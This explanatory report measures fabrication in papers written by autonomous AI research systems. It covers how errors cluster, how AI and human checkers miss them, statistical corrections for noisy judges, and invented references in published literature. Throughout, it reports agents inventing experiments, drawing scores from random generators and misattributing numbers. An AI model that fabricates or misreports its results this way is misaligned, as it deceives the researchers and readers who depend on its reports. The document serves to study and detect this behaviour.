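The papers came from three systems that write papers without human help, AI Scientist (2024), MLR-Agent (2025) and FARS (2026), and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference. Each conference paper had an AI system as its main author, but people could contribute.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Data | Experiment | Result | All fabrications | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
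| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 0% | 8.5% | 5.4% | 13.9% | 3.6% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 13.6% | 34.5% | 2.8% | 50.9% | 7.4% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 2.4% | 11.7% | 68.5% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 1.7% | 47.7% | 4.2% | 53.6% | 16.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

AI Scientist works from fixed datasets and existing code, which probably explains why it had no data fabrications. MLR-Agent has to find its own data and write its own code.

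Among the claims the agent could check, 37% were fabricated in the accepted conference papers and 14% in AI Scientist's papers. The accepted papers' overall fabrication rate appears lower than AI Scientist's only because the agent couldn't check most of their claims. In both groups, the claims it couldn't check may differ from those it could, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for all claims.

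According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, 83% of systems release their code but only 38% release the random seeds and the traces of what the system did. Without the seeds and traces, an independent researcher may be unable to repeat the original run.

### Testing the models on FabScore

The 144 papers contain an average of 48 claims each, and 21.2% of the claims are fabricated. If fabrications occurred independently, practically every paper would contain at least one. The percentages for the five sources imply that the agent found at least one fabrication in 69 of the 144 papers, or 48%.

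Some of this gap exists because FARS papers are much cleaner than the others. Applying the formula to each source separately lowers the prediction from 144 papers to about 119. The remaining gap comes from clustering within sources:

| Source | Papers with a fabrication | Independence predicts | Fabricated claims per affected paper | *ρ* that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 13 of 30 | 30 | 14 | about 0.5 |
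| MLR-Agent | 15 of 30 | 30 | 18 | near 1 |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 16 of 27 | 27 | 18 | about 0.4 |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 22 of 27 | 27 | 34 | about 0.7 |
| FARS | 3 of 30 | 5 | 2 | too few cases |

The values of *ρ* are rough because they assume that all papers from a source are equally long, but they are still far above the 0.05 used earlier to illustrate the margin of error for Kosmos. With a *ρ* of about 0.5, AI Scientist's 1,271 claims are about as informative as 55 to 60 independent claims.

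MLR-Agent is the most extreme case. Its affected papers averaged 18 fabricated claims, while its papers overall averaged fewer than 18 claims of any kind. Unless the affected papers were much longer than the others, nearly all of the claims in them were fabricated.

False claims probably cluster because many results share a cause. If a script takes its scores from a random number generator, every number in the resulting table is fabricated. The claim-level rate then depends on how many numbers the script prints, so one shortcut can count as thirty false claims.

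For FARS, 0.4% of claims were fabricated, and 10% of papers had at least one fabrication. If fabrications occurred independently, about 16% of papers would have one. But these percentages come from only about five fabricated claims in three of 30 papers. Five claims placed at random in 30 equally long papers would fall in three or fewer papers about 3% of the time, which suggests some clustering. Had they fallen in four papers, the result would have been unremarkable, so FARS is weak evidence for or against clustering.

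Assuming that failures are independent can work well for a system that rarely fails. Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. A language model judged each of the 135 submissions on an average of 17.6 integrity criteria, and a submission passed only if it met them all. The submissions failed 19.7% of the criteria. If these failures were independent, 98% of the submissions would fail overall, but 84% did. The prediction was closer for the most reliable agent, OpenAI's astra-6, which met 97.8% of the criteria. About 10 of its 15 submissions would be expected to pass, and 11 did.

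### Comparison with papers written by people

Errors also cluster in papers written by people. For *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) used software to recalculate 258,105 p-values from 16,695 articles. Researchers use p-values to judge whether a result is statistically significant. Half of the articles had at least one p-value that didn't match the other numbers reported with it, and one in eight had a mismatch large enough to change whether a result counted as significant.

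*Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* reports that 9.7% of individual p-values had a mismatch and 1.4% had a serious one. If mismatches were independent, 79% of articles with about 15 p-values each would have at least one, but only 50% did. The beta-binomial model fits with a *ρ* of about 0.2, lower than for any AI source except FARS. A low *ρ* makes sense if many of the mismatches are separate typing or rounding errors.

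One mistake can affect every result in an article written by people. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* describes an article in which all 15 tests were inconsistent, possibly because its authors had reported the wrong degrees of freedom throughout. The researchers excluded it as an outlier. Of the other 173 articles, 67 had at least one inconsistency.

These rates aren't directly comparable with FabScore's, because a mismatched p-value is usually a much smaller problem than an experiment that never took place. But an article-level rate can look alarming for ordinary human research too, since half of these psychology papers contain at least one mismatched p-value.

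### Article-level rates in other studies

The share of affected articles varies widely between AI systems. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) checked 117 papers written by three coding agents against the files behind them. Results didn't match the files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Codex often presented its papers as pilot studies, which limited what it could get wrong but also how much evidence it provided.

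An article-level rate also depends on what the checkers look for. In *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), volunteer researchers reviewed 140 of the system's papers, with access to the code, logs and raw results. They flagged integrity problems in 39 papers (27.9%), compared with FabScore's 10%, but they looked for invented citations, misleading experimental designs and contradictions within the text as well as fabricated results. Only 16 of the 282 reviews both formally flagged a paper and described fabricated results.

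The share of affected articles also depends on how many reviewers each paper had. In this sample, 45 papers had one reviewer, 48 had two and 47 had three. One in six reviews contained a flag. If every review had that same chance of a flag regardless of the paper, the formula predicts that 42 papers would have at least one. The actual number was close, at 39, so reviewers of the same paper agreed little more often than they would by chance. They may have noticed different problems, or some of the flags may have been wrong. With one reviewer per paper, the article-level rate would probably have been about 17% instead of 27.9%.

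FARS has safeguards that could explain its low rate in FabScore. Before it writes a paper, one agent links each central claim to the experiments and files that support it. The system later compares the numbers in the draft with those files. Chen and colleagues suggest that newer models and the division of work among several agents also helped. Despite their accurate reporting, only 16 of the 140 papers had an average rating at the reviewers' threshold for acceptance, and 14 of those had just one reviewer.

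### What the conference reviewers caught

Chen and colleagues found at least one fabrication in 59.3% of the accepted Agents4Science papers they examined and 81.5% of the rejected ones. Fabrication may have made rejection more likely, but with 27 papers in each group, the difference could also be due to chance. They included every accepted paper with code but only a sample of the rejected ones, so the combined rate of 70.4% doesn't describe the whole conference. To get an overall rate, they would have to weight the two groups by their true sizes.

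The conference used AI reviewers. A language model compared their reviews with the 1,027 fabricated claims that the coding agent had found in 38 papers, and judged that the reviewers had caught 142 (13.8%). They caught 51.9% of data fabrications, 32.5% of result fabrications and 10.2% of experiment fabrications. Of the 49 reviews that caught something, 63.3% relied on contradictions within the paper, and only 4.1% compared the paper with its code. A paper can describe an experiment with simulated results without contradicting itself, which helps to explain why the reviewers missed so many fabrications.

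The 13.8% probably understates how useful the reviews were. Reviewers received credit only for naming and criticising a particular fabricated claim, so a general warning that the results looked simulated didn't count. An editor also doesn't need a complete list of fabricated claims to reject a paper. The affected papers had an average of 27 such claims. If reviewers caught each one independently 13.8% of the time, they would catch at least one in 98% of these papers. The true share is probably lower because catches cluster in some papers. That share would better measure whether the reviewers could have kept fabricated work out of the conference, but Chen and colleagues don't report it.

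### How reliable FabScore's verdicts are

Six people with AI research experience checked the coding agent's detections in 30 of the papers. Two of them examined each detection and agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of the 144 detections (98.6% precision) and agreed with the agent about the type of fabrication in 119 of those 142. In most of the other 23, the agent had labeled the claim as result fabrication when the experiment itself didn't match the paper.

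The evaluators could see the agent's verdicts and explanations, which may have made them more likely to agree. But when Chen and colleagues ran the same test with a second agent, the evaluators rejected 67 of its 337 detections.

Nobody searched the papers for fabrications that the agents had missed, because that would have taken too much work. Recall is therefore unknown, but comparing the two agents gives an idea of it:

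| | Claude Code (used for the main results) | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Detections in the 30 papers | 144 | 337 |
| Confirmed | 142 | 270 |
| Precision | 98.6% | 80.1% |

If both agents judged the same claims, those papers contain at least 270 fabricated claims, and Claude Code found at most about 53% of them (142/270). Its recall is lower if it found any that Codex missed. However, the agents may have worked from different lists of claims. If Codex divided the same results into more claims, the two counts aren't comparable and the 53% limit doesn't hold.

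Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code because a false accusation of fabrication is serious, which is the right priority for judging individual papers. But missed cases matter just as much when estimating how common fabrication is. If Claude Code's recall was 53% across all 144 papers, the true claim-level fabrication rate would be about 40% instead of 21.2%.

The share of affected papers is less sensitive to missed claims. A paper with 20 fabricated claims counts as affected if the agent finds any of them, so even a recall of 50% is usually enough. If a paper has only one fabricated claim, an agent with that recall would miss it half the time. FabScore's article-level rates are therefore probably most reliable for the sources with the most fabrication and least reliable for FARS, which had one or two fabricated claims per affected paper.

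Clustering also makes the validation less certain. Given the mix of sources in the 30 papers, the average rates predict about 295 detections, but Claude Code made 144, so the evaluators may have seen few of the papers with the most fabrication.

### Whether "fabrication" is the right word

There is a case for Chen and colleagues' broad definition of fabrication, which includes honest coding mistakes. A reader can't tell whether a success rate of 85.5% came from a random number generator or a wrong formula. The cause also matters little to someone about to rely on the number, because in both cases the paper describes a measurement that nobody made.

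The cause of a false claim affects whether it can be put right, because correcting the code can fix a wrong formula but not an experiment that never took place. The breakdown by cause suggests that simulated or fixed values account for about 520 of the fabricated claims, and synthetic data presented as real for about 60 more. Together they make up about 8% of all claims. Wrong formulas and departures from the described procedure account for about 500 claims, which are better described as errors or misreporting.

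The instructions to the coding agent also go further than the evidence allows. They call it a "deliberate mis-mapping" when one run's result is reported as another's, although code and logs can't show intent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues call the same thing misattribution. They recommend detection and sanctions for invented results, but for real numbers that end up in the wrong place they recommend clearly labelled result files and software that copies numbers from them into the paper.

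Misattribution and similar mismatches seem to be the larger problem with recent agents. *Into the Unknown* found that submissions failed 52% of the criteria on whether the paper matched its code, but only 1% of those on hard-coded values. In a typical failure, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. FabScore used a different judge and different tasks, so these results don't prove that newer agents invent less than the older systems it covered.

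FabScore's definition is too narrow in another respect. Its agent isn't allowed to call a claim fabricated merely because the code for it is missing. This protects researchers who forgot to upload a file, but a number that a model invented without writing any code would also count as unverifiable rather than fabricated. Alfaqeeh and colleagues similarly didn't classify six numbers as fabricated when they couldn't find them in the agents' files, since an agent might have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from earlier literature.

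The 21.2% is therefore best read as the share of results that conflict with the paper's own files. It includes many mistakes that aren't fabrications and leaves out any fabrications among the 28.8% of claims that the agent couldn't verify.

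## Errors made by the people and models that check claims

People and language models that check claims pass some false claims and flag some correct ones. A checker's sensitivity is the share of false claims it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct claims it leaves unflagged. Evaluators often publish accuracy figures without knowing either number. FabScore's sensitivity, for example, is unknown.

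### Effect on the average

If a share *p* of all claims is false, the share that the checker flags is

observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The observed rate of false claims includes both the false claims a checker catches and the correct claims it wrongly flags. Suppose 0.5% of claims are false and the checker has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 10,000 claims, 50 are false, and the checker flags 45 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,950 correct claims. The observed rate is therefore about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate.

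Misses and false alarms cancel out only when the true rate is

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

A checker that accepts some false claims and rejects some true ones measures accuracy correctly at only one level. It underrates text that is more accurate than that and overrates text that is less accurate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues use the example of a model that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its score is correct only when the true accuracy is 75%. It would give a score of 89% to text that is 98% accurate and 60% to text that is 50% accurate, shrinking a 48-point gap to 29 points.

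### Correcting the average

An evaluator who knows the checker's sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for *p*. The result is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01445 − 0.01)/0.89, which gives the true rate of 0.5%.

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from claims that people have also checked, and small errors in these estimates can ruin the correction. This can happen when the denominator, called Youden's *J*, is close to zero. *J* is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags correct claims as often as false ones. Errors in the numerator are divided by *J*, so a *J* of 0.1 makes them ten times larger.

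Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a *J* that low in practice. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its *J* was about 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Evaluators can save work by measuring a checker on one model's answers and reusing the result for another's. In biology, this shortcut made the corrected figures favour the less accurate model with high confidence.

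The correction is also unstable when false claims are so rare that most flags are false alarms. If the evaluator in the example estimates specificity at 99.5% instead of 99%, the corrected rate doubles to about 1.1%, and at 98.5% it falls below zero. To estimate specificity to within half a percentage point, people would have to check about 1,500 correct claims. With that many human verdicts on randomly chosen claims, it would be better to ignore the checker, because the verdicts alone would give the rate of false claims to within about 0.4 points, compared with about 0.6 for the corrected rate.

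Several evaluations from 2026 had this problem. One of them, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. The model was right about 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%, so correcting for its false alarms turns any observed rate of similar pairs below 3.2% into zero. But 94 pairs are too few to estimate that threshold precisely, since the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1% to 9%.

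*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often language models recommended items that weren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model with a recall of roughly 0.2 flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where people confirmed 23 defects, so no formula could recover the defect rate from its flags.

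### Effect on single verdicts

Even a perfectly corrected average doesn't reveal which flags are right. In the example, the checker flags about 145 claims and only 45 of them are false, so its precision is 31%. Precision depends heavily on how common false claims are:

| Share of claims that are false | Share flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 96% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 83% |
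| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 8% |

The checker is the same in every row. A developer who tests it on a benchmark with many false claims will therefore see much higher precision than a publisher who runs it on text with few.

A checker's overall accuracy is an even poorer guide. When 0.5% of claims are false, this checker gives the right verdict 99.0% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.5% of the time.

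The flags are still useful if a person rechecks them. An editor would check 145 claims instead of 10,000 and find 45 of the 50 false ones. Only about one in 2,000 of the unflagged claims would be false. But an editor who deleted every flagged claim would remove about two correct claims for each false one.

False alarms also accumulate over an article. A checker with 99% specificity will flag at least one claim in 39% of error-free 50-claim articles if its false alarms are independent. An article-level fabrication rate based on unchecked flags could therefore be high even when the articles contain no errors.

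An average can be nearly right even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. The model that checked recommendations in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false-positive and 16 false-negative errors, apparently on about 200 items. It misjudged about 12% of the items, but the errors partly cancelled out, so the rate was off by only four percentage points.

### Combining model verdicts with human ones

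Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, combines a model's verdicts on many claims with human verdicts on a few. It measures the model's average error on the claims that people have checked and subtracts it from the model's result for the rest. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimator as

*θ* = (1/*n*) Σ *Ŷ*ᵢ − (1/*m*) Σ (*Ŷ*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ)

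Here *n* is the number of claims that only the model has checked, and *m* is the number that people have also checked. For estimating the share of false claims, *Ŷ* is 1 if the model flags a claim and *Y* is 1 if people judge it false.

Suppose that a model checks 10,000 claims and flags 12% of them. The model and human experts also check another 200 claims, drawn at random from the same collection:

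| | Experts: false | Experts: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the claim | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Model doesn't flag it | 4 | 170 | 174 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

The model flags 13% of these 200 claims, but only 9% are false, so its rate is four points too high. Subtracting four points from 12% gives an estimate of 8%.

A refined version, called PPI++, controls how much weight the model gets:

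*θ* = human rate + *λ* × (model's rate on the 10,000 − model's rate on the 200)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the model's verdicts. The best *λ* is the covariance of the human and model verdicts divided by the variance of the model's verdicts, multiplied by *n*/(*n* + *m*). In the example, it is about 0.5, so the estimate is 9% + 0.5 × (12% − 13%), or 8.5%.

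| Method | Estimated false rate | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 12.0% | 0.6 points |
| Experts alone | 9.0% | 4.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 7.6% | 5.2 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 8.0% | 3.9 points |
| PPI++ | 8.5% | 3.2 points |

The model's own margin is tiny because it covers only sampling error, not the model's mistakes. The basic method is hardly better than using the experts alone, while PPI++ is clearly better. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worst here, in line with a proof by Chen, Lu and colleagues that it has higher variance in large samples than basic prediction-powered inference.

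### How many human checks a model can replace

A formula that Arawjo (2026) recommends in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives the number of human verdicts that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = *m* / (1 − *r*² × (1 − *m*/*N*))

*N* is the total number of claims and *r* is the correlation between the model's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, *r*² is 0.37, so the 200 human verdicts are equivalent to about 312. Arawjo's simulations suggest that *r*² should be at least 0.4 and that a model below 0.2 isn't worth using.

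The gain is small when false claims are rare. If a fifth of the claims are false, the earlier checker, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, has an *r*² of 0.83 and could make each human verdict as informative as almost six verdicts without the checker. If 0.5% are false, *r*² drops to 0.28 and each verdict is worth at most 1.4. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can save more than half of the human labels. That limit applies when 0.5% of the claims are false, because the checker is right 99.0% of the time and 99.5% of the claims are true.

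Recent work mostly uses these corrections to rank chatbots. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applied prediction-powered inference to about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with the human preference 68% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on similar data and found that it removed most of the bias in six models' win rates. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to beat the same number of human labels used alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

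Arawjo also simulated a test of writing instructions that made a chatbot's feedback plainer and shorter. The instructions improved the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25, but the simulated judge was biased toward long answers, and its scores showed no difference. With 15 human labels for each version, prediction-powered inference estimated the improvement at 1.43 points. By a common measure, the judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83, which many researchers would have considered high enough to trust its scores. A judge with high agreement can still have a small consistent bias, which looks like a real effect when there are enough items.

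### When the corrections fail

Prediction-powered inference requires people to check a random sample of the claims under evaluation. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume earlier results don't affect which items people check, and develops a version for rankings in which they do. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and warns against using those labels to improve the judge model's instructions.

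Thirty labels are far too few to catch rare fabrications reliably. If 0.5% of claims are false, a random sample of 30 has an 86% chance of containing no false claims. If the model also flags none of the 30, the method treats the model as error-free.

Reusing an existing benchmark instead of checking new claims can bias the estimate if the benchmark has a different share of false claims from the real collection. Suppose that half of the benchmark's claims are false and the checker again has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 45.5% of the benchmark, 4.5 percentage points too few. Basic prediction-powered inference would add those 4.5 points to the 1.4% it flags in the real collection, giving an estimate of 5.9%, although the true rate is 0.5%.

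The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 0.5%, and Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But it works only if the checker's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, and Fiedler's biology results show that they can differ greatly even between two models answering the same questions. Checking a fresh random sample is safer than either method if the evaluator has the resources to do it.

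### How well models detect false science

*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice false statements in scientific explanations. They took highly rated answers from Reddit's AskScience forum and had a model introduce an error, either by negating a statement or by replacing a term, such as "DNA" with "RNA". Human annotators kept only the 1,001 altered answers that were plausible but false.

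When GPT-4o saw one answer at a time, it correctly judged whether the answer was false 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, Gemma-3-27B, was correct 71% of the time. GPT-4o's published scores imply that it flagged about 67% of false answers and about 33% of true ones. At those rates, if 2% of answers were false, only about 4% of the answers it flagged would be false.

The models were often wrong about where the error was. GPT-4o located 47% of the replaced terms. Wang and colleagues analysed 5,826 wrong locations given by the open models and found that about 61% were unrelated to the actual error. A model can therefore be scored as correct for flagging a false answer even when it has misidentified the error.

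GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 60% when it saw the true and false versions side by side and had to pick the false one. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing the two versions is harder than judging each one separately, but this wasn't true of Gemma-3-12B, whose accuracy rose from 65% to 71%.

The benchmark probably makes models look somewhat worse than they are. The answers it counts as correct are popular forum posts, which may contain errors, and the models received no sources. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

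Systems entered in the SciHal 2025 competition had to decide whether a research abstract supported a claim from an AI research assistant, contradicted it, or did neither. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which combined three small models trained for this kind of task. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.60 across the three categories. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.49 and GPT-4o 0.43 when prompted without further training.

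These scores are weak evidence of performance on ordinary claims, because the test set contained only cases where an expert and a language model had initially disagreed. This selection left out the easy claims and especially disadvantaged large language models, which may repeat the mistakes of the model used to select the cases. Schopf and colleagues also found nearly identical claims with different labels. When a claim included information that was missing from the source, annotators sometimes labeled it unverifiable and sometimes contradicted.

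Splitting claims into smaller parts, which FActScore made popular, lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 0.49 to 0.44. The model rejected a whole claim if one detail lacked support, while the experts tended to accept it if the general meaning was right. A model this strict may be the better checker when every detail matters, even though it agrees less with the experts.

In results from 2026, accuracy varies more with the task than with the model's age. GPT-5.4 recognised 87% of similar review comments at a specificity of 97%, while the judge in *Catching One in Five* missed about four defects in five. On biology answers written by Gemma 3, Gemma 4 31B had a *J* of only 0.18. None of these tasks is the same as finding a fabricated result in a paper, so evaluators should test a checker on the kind of text they want it to check.

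### Disagreement between human graders

All these comparisons use human verdicts as the standard, but people often disagree about scientific claims. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotators assessed 958 claims written by language models and agreed 72% of the time on whether a claim was supported. Agreement was similar among SciConBench's doctors (69%), ReFACT's annotators (73%) and WikiCrow's graders (31 of 40 statements).

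Some of this agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa (*κ*) of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa between annotators was 0.30 for the 958 claims overall, 0.57 in the life sciences and only 0.06 in the arts and humanities, where annotators still agreed 73% of the time. VeriScore, an automatic checker, agreed with the annotators on 69% of claims (*κ* = 0.27), about as closely as they agreed with each other.

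If two graders are equally accurate and make independent errors, 72% agreement means that each is wrong about 17% of the time. If they were as likely to reject a true claim as to accept a false one, they would score a text that is 98% accurate at about 82%. A majority vote among three such graders would reduce the error rate to about 8%. Real graders share some misconceptions, which a vote can't correct, and some claims have no clear answer.

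People agree much more when they are given the evidence than when they have to find it. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared answers from 17 language models with verified reference answers, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. Checking a number in a paper against a results file is a similar task, so human verdicts should be more reliable there than on whether the literature supports a broad conclusion.

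### Rare errors and human attention

People who search for something rare often miss it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for objects in images. The participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 12% of cancers in a set of mammograms where cancer was common, and 30% of the same cancers when cancer was as rare as in ordinary screening.

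Researchers disagree about why people miss targets more often when they are rare. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many misses disappear if they can correct a hasty response. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to mind wandering. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says that most attempts to reduce the effect have failed.

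These findings apply only partly to fact-checking. Someone who gives up early on an X-ray declares it clear, which causes misses. A grader who gives up looking for a source may instead mark the claim as unsupported, which causes false alarms. The closest parallel is a grader who, after hundreds of correct claims in a row, starts to approve plausible ones without opening the source. Graders can usually revise their verdicts, which should help with hasty mistakes but not with lapses of attention.

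If the effect occurs, it would also make the Rogan–Gladen correction less accurate. Suppose a grader catches 93% of false claims in a test where half are false, but only 70% in real text where 1% are false, with a specificity of 99% in both. Correcting with the 93% figure would give an estimated false rate of 0.75% instead of the true 1%. To avoid this, evaluators could plant a few known false claims in the real text and measure the share that graders catch.

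### Reviewers and planted errors

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about two thirds of the major errors.

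Training made little difference in that trial, and a Cochrane review of ten studies concludes that training may improve error detection slightly. *The Peer Review Process* reports an earlier experiment, from 1998, in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five.

The averages may understate how many errors reviewers notice, because a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list the others. But the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation, the error that reviewers caught most often.

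Journals also use more than one reviewer. If each independently found 29% of the major errors, three would find 64% between them. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

Reviewers may do even worse with fabricated results, because an invented trial can have a flawless design. A reviewer would need to see the data or a trial registration, or ask the people who supposedly ran the trial, to discover that it never took place.

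## Fabricated references that reached published papers

References are the easiest part of a scientific text to check. Each one gives a title, its authors and usually a journal and year, so a reader can look the work up without understanding the research. Graders also have less room to disagree about whether a work exists than about its findings. Software can do most of the searching, and in 2026 two research teams each published a check of about 100 million references.

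A cited work can exist without supporting the claim it is cited for, because it may report something else or deal with a different subject. In July 2026, the *PLOS One* editors retracted a paper about producing a bacterial toxin, and their notice, *Retraction* (2026), lists 19 suspect references. The editors describe eight as unretrievable, three as apparently containing errors, and eight as apparently irrelevant where the paper cited them. A program that only checks whether a cited work can be found would have passed the last eight.

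A claim with an invented reference may still be true, and real evidence for it may exist elsewhere, but the reader can't use that reference to check it.

### Counting references that match nothing

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online before peer review. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The rest were a random 10% of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

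The check had four steps:

1. The researchers took the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two databases of academic works. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works. The unmatched share fell from 4.9% to 2.33%.
3. The researchers extracted the remaining titles again, because faulty extraction had caused many of the misses, and repeated the search. The unmatched share fell to 1.54%.
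4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a matching record or several papers that cited a work with the same title.

The references left after the fourth step aren't all inventions. Some are real works with garbled titles, and others are real works that the databases don't cover. Such misses also occurred before people used language models, and their rate was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier rate as a baseline and attribute only the excess to language models:

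invented references ≈ unmatched references − baseline rate × all references

Suppose that 0.5% of references were unmatched before 2023, and that 0.8% of a million references are unmatched now. Of these 8,000 unmatched references, about 5,000 are ordinary misses and 3,000 are fabricated. Each unmatched reference has a 37.5% chance of being fabricated, and the estimated total can be right even though nobody knows which ones are.

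Zhao and colleagues used a regression to estimate the excess, which by August 2025 had reached these levels:

| Collection | References checked, 2020–2025 | Estimated invented share, August 2025 | Estimated inventions that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

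They estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, and that number must have been scaled up from the sample. At a rate of 0.27%, 8,140 invented references would require about three million references a month, but the 10% sample contains fewer than 300,000.

This method doesn't require a perfect search. If a program misreads one title in 200, the errors don't affect the estimate as long as it misread the same share before ChatGPT. But the estimate depends on the baseline staying the same. If authors have begun to cite more works that the databases lack, some of the excess consists of real works. In PubMed Central, a baseline shift of 0.05 percentage points would change the August estimate by about 1,500 references, or 18%.

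There is decent evidence that language models caused most of the rise. The unmatched rate began to climb in 2023 in all four collections, which differ in format and subject. Within arXiv, the rate is higher in subfields where abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44). Zhao and colleagues found the same relationship between individual papers. The subfield correlation alone would be weak evidence, since a fast-moving field might both use more AI and cite more works that no database covers.

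They consider their estimate a lower bound because they checked only titles. Their check misses references that pair a real title with an invented journal, as well as invented titles that several papers have copied from one another. The estimate does seem to be a lower bound, as long as the baseline hasn't changed much.

### How the inventions are spread

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a few authors with mostly invented reference lists could explain the rise. The table shows how much the share of papers in two groups grew, in percentage points:

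| Collection | Papers with up to 10% of references unmatched | Papers with at least 50% unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +3.6 | +0.10 |
| bioRxiv | +1.5 | +0.17 |
| SSRN | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| PubMed Central | +1.4 | +0.02 |

In every collection, papers with a few unmatched references became more common much faster than papers with mostly unmatched ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabricated references are spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few.

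That is true of papers but less clearly true of references, because one paper can contain as many fabricated references as dozens of others combined. On SSRN, the heavily affected papers (two percentage points) have at least half of their references unmatched, while the lightly affected papers (7.4 points) have at most a tenth unmatched. If reference lists are equally long, the heavily affected papers account for more of the new unmatched references.

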